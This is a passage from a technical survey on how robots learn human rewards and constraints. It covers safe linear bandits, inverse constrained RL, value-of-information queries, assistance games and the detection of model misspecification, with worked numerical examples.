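| Chosen starts and goals (Qiu and colleagues) | Known | Known | Takes paths that small changes cannot improve | An unsafe start or goal |

Three of the methods assume the robot knows the reward, so they can treat a preference as a rule. Someone who mildly dislikes a dirty carpet may say the robot must not cross it, even if they would accept some dirt to get an urgent parcel. If a demonstrator walks around a draughty spot, Qiu and colleagues' robot would infer an obstacle there. These errors make a robot too cautious, whereas ReQueST's penalties can make it not cautious enough.

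### How many samples a safe choice needs

In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) ask how much data a learner needs to find the best safe option when it knows neither the rewards nor the constraints. In their *linear bandit*, each option x is a list of known features, with a reward θ·x and a safety score μ·x that must not exceed a known limit. Each time the learner tries an option, it sees both values with random noise.

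The learner does not have to find out everything about every option. Suppose there are three routes:

| Route | Reward | Safety score relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0.50 below |
| Workshop | 0.89 | 0.50 above |
| Yard | 0.40 | 0.01 above |

Detecting a difference of size Δ takes a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/Δ². The learner can therefore use little data to rule out the workshop, which is clearly unsafe, and the yard, which is clearly worse than the corridor. Each of these takes about 1/0.5², or 4 units of data, as does showing that the corridor is safe. Finding out whether the yard is safe would take about 10,000 units and would not change the choice.

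The algorithm, BESIDE, works in rounds. In each round it first refines its estimates of safety and then its estimates of reward, but spends little on any option that it can already rule out for either reason. Camilleri and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples is at most of the order of

(d/ε²)·[ln(m·N) + ln(1/δ)]

when the learner can choose any of the options it samples. Here d is the number of features, m the number of constraints, N the number of options, ε the error allowed and δ the probability of failure. Extra constraints add little because m appears only inside a logarithm. But the chosen option may exceed the safety limit by up to ε, and making this excess ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

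They also show why a learner should not sample only to compare rewards. In one problem with two options, doing so takes at least on the order of 1/ε³ samples, while BESIDE needs about 1/ε², or roughly 100 times fewer when ε = 0.01.

In the 2022 simulations, BESIDE needed up to about half as many samples as a method that first estimated the safety of every option and then looked for the best safe one. A simplified version trained a classifier to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, while limiting the share of its positive predictions that were wrong. For any given share, it needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The theory assumes that the noise averages to zero, so it does not cover people who consistently misjudge what is safe.

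If the robot already knows the rewards, it only needs to check the options that would earn more than the best one it knows to be safe. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*. In a driving simulation, they found that preferences learned as constraints carried over to new situations better than preferences built into the reward. The later results from CoCoRL agree with this finding.

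Only the option that BESIDE finally chooses has to be safe. It can try unsafe options any number of times before then, which is acceptable if trying one means asking a question or running a simulation, but not if it means driving across the yard.

### Exploring to find out what an expert avoids

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to tasks with many steps. The robot knows the reward but not the dynamics. As in Lindner, Krause and Ramponi's work on rewards, it has to move around to learn, and in each state it visits it sees what an expert would do. The expert earns as much as the constraint allows, so any action that would earn more than anything the expert does must break the constraint. The robot needs to know the dynamics to recognise such an action, because it has to work out where the action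 would lead.

The simpler of two algorithms, BEAR, explores wherever the robot is most uncertain about the constraint. The number of samples it needs is at most of the order of

σ²·S·A / ((1 − γ)²·ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the error allowed in the total cost of a policy. The factor σ grows as the smallest difference in reward between the expert's behaviour and an alternative shrinks. On a floor with 100 tiles and four moves, with γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a smallest difference of 0.1 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 500 billion samples. As a worst-case guarantee, it says little about how many samples a robot would need in practice.

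The second algorithm, PCSE, considers only policies that could be the best safe one. In 2024 tests of six exploration methods on four small grids, it needed the fewest samples. In two of the grids, it did not find every forbidden square, because some had no effect on the expert's route.

PCSE can break the constraint while it explores. It allows policies to exceed the estimated minimum cost by a margin that shrinks as the robot learns. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, this margin starts at 40, but no policy can have a total cost above 10, so at first the limit excludes no policies. PCSE also favours policies with high rewards, because those policies are most likely to reveal constraints that affect the expert. Early in training, the robot may therefore try the shortcuts that the expert avoids, so a physical robot would need to do this exploration in a simulator.

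## Deciding which uncertainty to reduce first

After the person on the tiled floor took the detour, the robot assigned a 29% probability to (1) a dislike of wet tiles, 11% to (2) carelessness, 29% to (3) a false belief that the shortcut is blocked, and 30% to (4) a rule against the shortcut. The robot now must cross the same floor on an errand for this person. It should take the detour under (1) and (4), and the shortcut under (2) and (3). If either mistake loses 1 point, the detour is the better choice, but it has a 41% chance of being wrong.

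### The value of information

Suppose that the robot has time for one query before it sets off. The *value of information* of a query is the expected improvement in the robot's decision:

VOI(query) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a,h) | response] ] − maxₐ E[U(a,h)]

U(a,h) is the number of points the robot gets for action a if h is the true explanation. In the first term, the robot waits for the response and then takes the action that looks best. In the second, it acts immediately. If the robot's probabilities are right, the difference can't be negative, because the robot can ignore the response. The query is worth making if the difference exceeds the points lost by asking, as with the calibration questions about p in the off-switch example.

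Unlike information gain, the value of information is in points, and it is zero if the robot would do the same thing whatever the response. The robot could choose between three queries:

- Query A lengthens the detour to 16 steps and watches which route the person takes.
- Query B shows the person that the shortcut is open and watches again.
- Query C offers the person two other routes of 4 and 6 steps, both dry and open.

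| Query | Information gain | Chance of a mistake afterwards | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.407 | – |
| A | 0.86 bits | 0.299 | 0.108 |
| B | 0.76 bits | 0.053 | 0.354 |
| C | 0.10 bits | 0.370 | 0.037 |

Query A provides the most information, but query B is more than three times as valuable. Under query A, almost everyone takes the shortcut unless a rule forbids it, so the robot learns whether there is a rule. But if the person takes the shortcut, a dislike of wet tiles and a false belief are still equally likely, at 42% each, and the right route depends on which is true. Query B separates those two explanations. If the person still takes the detour, the robot can be 92% sure that it should too, and if they switch to the shortcut, it can be 99% sure that it should do the same. Query C mainly tests for carelessness, which was already unlikely.

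Deducting only 1 point for breaking a rule treats the rule as a penalty. If the robot instead refuses to take the shortcut while a rule might forbid it, queries A and B keep the same value, because in this model anyone who takes the shortcut proves there is no rule. Query C becomes worthless, since neither response can rule out explanation (4).

The best query also depends on the errand. Suppose the robot's own detour also takes 16 steps. Even someone who loses 4 points on a wet tile would now want the robot to take the shortcut, so a rule is the only reason to avoid the shortcut. A robot that refuses to risk breaking a rule takes the detour, which has a 70% chance of being a mistake. Query A reduces that chance to less than 1%, and query B only to 34%. Both queries provide as much information as before, but the robot should now ask about the rule first.

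The number of trips also matters. If the robot will make the original trip a hundred times, query B is worth about 35 points, so it may be worth making even if it loses more points than it could save on one trip.

### Looking further than one answer

The formula above assumes that the robot acts after a single response, which can make useful questions look worthless. Suppose that a robot is 80% sure which of two routes is better, and can ask someone who is right 70% of the time. If the person disagrees, the robot will still be 63% sure of its first choice, so one answer can't change its decision and has no value. But if the person could give two independent answers and both disagreed with the robot, its confidence would fall to 42% and it would switch routes. Asking for two answers therefore reduces its overall chance of a mistake by 0.026.

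The first answer has an information gain of 0.08 bits. Information gain also takes less computation than the value of information, because the robot doesn't have to replan for every possible response. It is therefore a common substitute, even though it doesn't account for how the robot will use the answer.

Even information gain takes a lot of computation when the reward model is a neural network, because the robot needs a probability distribution over the network's weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces this computation by letting the weights vary in only 200 directions, found by briefly training the network on a few comparisons. The paper's networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone would need a covariance matrix with about 17 million entries, compared with 40,000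 for 200 directions. After each answer, the method updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It then draws 100 possible reward models and picks the comparison with the highest information gain.

The method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each. It was about five times faster than training an ensemble of five networks. Zhou and Biyik also tested two other ways of choosing comparisons, but only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

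The better predictions did not lead to clearly better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies from all the active methods performed similarly, and either matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The main tests used simulated answers from a single noisily rational person. No method predicted preferences well from the answers of a crowd of real annotators, who may have wanted different things.

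### Advising a person whose biases are unknown

A robot that is uncertain about both the reward and the person's biases can plan its questions and its help together. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant that suggests actions to someone solving a new problem, such as an architect designing a house for a new client. The person decides whether to follow each suggestion. The assistant knows the dynamics of the problem but must infer the reward and the biases from how the person reacts.

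Its model of the person has two stages. The person first chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, then uses the same rule with a separate β to choose between that action and the suggested one. Both choices depend on the person's own, possibly biased, view of how valuable the actions are. A rejection may mean that the suggestion was bad or that the person misjudged it, so the assistant updates its belief about both possibilities.

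The assistant chooses suggestions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a branching tree. Each simulation starts by drawing one combination of reward and biases from the assistant's current belief, then predicts how a person with that combination would react. A branch in which the person rejects a suggestion therefore contains mainly simulations of people who would reject it. This means the tree represents what the assistant would believe after each reaction. The estimated value of a suggestion then includes the benefit of learning from the reaction, so the assistant never has to decide separately whether to learn about the reward or the biases.

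De Peuter and Kaski tested this on two problems with simulated people. In the first, the person planned a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of the simulated people refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, from the 18th interaction onwards, people with the assistant made significantly better plans than those with any of the alternatives. An assistant that could also change the plan directly was ahead from the eighth interaction. After 11 interactions, versions that assumed everyone or nobody had this bias fell behind the one that inferred it.

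In the second problem, the person managed stocks of three products and overestimated or underestimated demand. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs.

| Help the person received | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 124 |
| Assistant took over by default, but could hand back single decisions | 163 |
| Assistant watched 10 decisions, then took over | 166 |
| Assistant could advise or act | 175 |
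| Assistant only advised | 186 |
| Assistant knew the true reward and acted alone | 188 |

Advice did almost as well as perfect automation, but the person had to make all 50 decisions. A person with time for only a few did better by letting the assistant take over from the start, without it learning anything about them.

Better inference explains only part of the advantage of advice. De Peuter and Kaski found that the advising assistant estimated the reward slightly more accurately than the automated methods did, but considered the difference too small to explain the results. A more important reason was that people usually rejected bad suggestions, whereas an automated assistant's bad actions took effect immediately. This protection fails if a bias makes people accept bad advice. The simulated people also behaved according to the assistant's model of them, so the tests don't show what happens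 when that model is wrong.

### Planning around a person who makes mistakes

In an assistance game, the robot's best plan depends on how the person will respond, and the person's best action depends on the robot's plan. The original method solved this by searching over rules that specify the person's action for every possible θ. Four actions and six possible values of θ give 4⁶, or 4,096, rules, and 20 values give about a trillion.

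Malik and colleagues showed in 2018 that this search is unnecessary. The person knows θ, so once the robot has a candidate plan, it can calculate how much each of the person's actions would be worth to them and predict what they will do. Their generalised Bellman update is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ·Σ_aᴴ π_H(aᴴ | Q_H(s,aᴴ,σ)) · Σₛ′ T(s′|s,aᴴ,aᴿ)·α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

Here the state s includes θ. The robot's plan σ consists of an action aᴿ to take now and, for each action aᴴ the person might take, a further plan v(aᴴ). Following σ from state s gives an expected reward of α_σ(s). π_H turns the values Q_H of the person's actions into probabilities. If π_H gives the highest-valued action probability 1, the person is perfectly rational, as in the original game. π_H can also be the Boltzmann rule, or any other rule that depends only on these values.

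The update doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational, but the designer still has to supply π_H, including β. Q_H is also computed from the real dynamics, so the update as it stands doesn't cover a person who plans with false beliefs.

Malik and colleagues tested the version that assumes a perfectly rational person on a cooking game in which only the person knows the recipe. With three possible recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than a third of a second even with six.

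They also tried different kinds of simulated people. When the person chose actions that would teach the robot the recipe, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if the person's choices were noisy. When the person ignored the robot's need to learn, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was rational and 40% if not. In this game, whether the person was teaching mattered more than how rational they were. In a real kitchen, it might therefore be worth finding out whether the person is teaching before estimating β precisely.

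Planning is still intractable in general, but later work has found easier cases. The algorithm in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* first checks whether the person can signal every goal without losing reward. If so, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. If not, it reports that the method doesn't apply.

### Which model of the person trains the best assistant

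*AssistanceZero* (2025) takes a different approach to very large games. A person builds a house from blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the design. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, too many for any computer to list, so a neural network predicts which of ten types of block belongs at each of the 1,100 positions. This takes only 11,000 probabilities, which are enough to estimate the reward for placing a block because the reward counts correct and incorrect changes. The network also predicts the person's next action, and a tree search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's action.

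With one fixed model of the person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict the goal and to help at the same time, built almost nothing.

The researchers then compared eight models of the person. Two were reward-optimising models, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational. Another three imitated recordings of five people building houses, alone in half of the 18 sessions and with a human helper in the other half. The last three combined imitation with planning. The table shows both reward-optimising models, and the imitation and combined models that used all the recordings.

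| Model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-optimising, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-optimising, with tree search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Each assistant trained with one of the eight human models and was tested with all of them. The assistants trained with the two reward-optimising models did worst, and those trained with imitation and planning did best. An assistant that learns to help an efficient builder is poorly prepared for someone who is slower and makes different mistakes. The imitation models also use the person's earlier actions, so a single model can represent people of different skill levels without a separate estimate of β for each.

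These cross-tests favour models that learned from human data, because six of the eight test partners also learned from it. Only one of the eight assistants, trained with imitation and planning, worked with real people. The 16 participants needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. The study doesn't show how well they would have done with an assistant trained on a reward-optimising model.

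### Learning to cooperate without a model

If the person and the assistant play the same game many times, they could learn to work together without modelling each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person's preference can change in every round. The person sees the preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then see the reward.

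A joint policy specifies what the person does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each action. With N preferences, M_H actions for the person and M_A for the assistant, the number of joint policies is

M_H^N · M_A^(M_H)

With ten preferences and five actions each, this is about 31 billion. An approximate solution is still feasible because the problem has diminishing returns, and efficient algorithms exist for such problems. The assistant's responses give the person a menu, from which they choose the best item for their current preference, and adding an item helps less when the menu already has many.

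Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to construct a learning algorithm for each player. Together, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned, minus a shortfall. The limit on the total shortfall grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the limit on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the limit on the total grows as √T, and halving the average limit takes only about four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general, unless two classes of computational problems are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not.

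The person's algorithm rarely changes its policy, to give the assistant time to adapt. The assistant sees the reward after every round, so it doesn't need to assume anything about β or the person's beliefs. But a household robot doesn't usually see the reward, and few people would follow a prescribed algorithm. The theorem therefore describes what two cooperating programs could achieve, but doesn't establish how well a robot could learn from an ordinary person.

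### When every explanation is wrong

A robot calculates both information gain and the value of information from the explanations it already has, so it can't use either to detect that the true explanation is missing. Suppose the person on the tiled floor later has a third choice, a dry route of 12 steps, and takes it because it passes a friend's desk. None of the robot's four explanations includes friends. Three of them give this choice a probability of about 6 in a million, while the fourth, carelessness, gives it about 8%. The robot becomes more than 99.9% sure that the person is careless, so it takes the shortcut on its own errand. By its own calculation, no query could now be worth more than 0.0004 points.

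Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a low β as a warning that the robot's model is missing something. Their robot keeps a joint belief b(θ,β) and checks whether, for every θ,

the most likely β given θ < ε

where ε is a threshold that the designer chooses. If one θ explains the person's behaviour well, its β will be high and the test will fail. If the most likely β is low for every θ, the robot has no good explanation. Because of the ambiguity of scale, the test requires all the vectors θ to have the same length.

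In one example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's only features are how efficient the movement is, how close the cup stays to the table and how far it stays from a laptop. When a person guided the arm to keep the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right θ and a fairly high β, despite the noise in the movement. The researchers then gave it a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among its features. The robot's belief spread out over all possible θ, with β at its lowest values.

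Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask for clarification when it can't explain a correction. In other settings, it could discard the correction and carry on with its task. Discarding the correction prevents the robot from learning something false, but it also means the robot keeps doing whatever the person was trying to change.

Calculating the joint belief takes a lot of computation. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues used 1,500 sampled trajectories in place of all possible ones and considered only a limited number of values for θ and β. For corrections, which need an immediate response, they estimated β first and then used that estimate to decide how much to learn about θ.

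The idea is still in use. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* leaves out actions that are very unlikely under every goal, on the grounds that a robot that saw such an action would typically lose confidence in its model and not act.

A missing feature may still go unnoticed if another feature can explain the same behavior. If the person always sits beside the laptop, a demonstration of keeping the cup away from their body will look like a slightly noisy demonstration of keeping it away from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this mistake becomes more likely as the robot considers more possible rewards, because one of them will usually fit a single demonstration fairly well. They say that only much more human input can solve this, since eventually no single reward will fit all of it. In this example, though, one demonstration with the laptop across the room could be enough.
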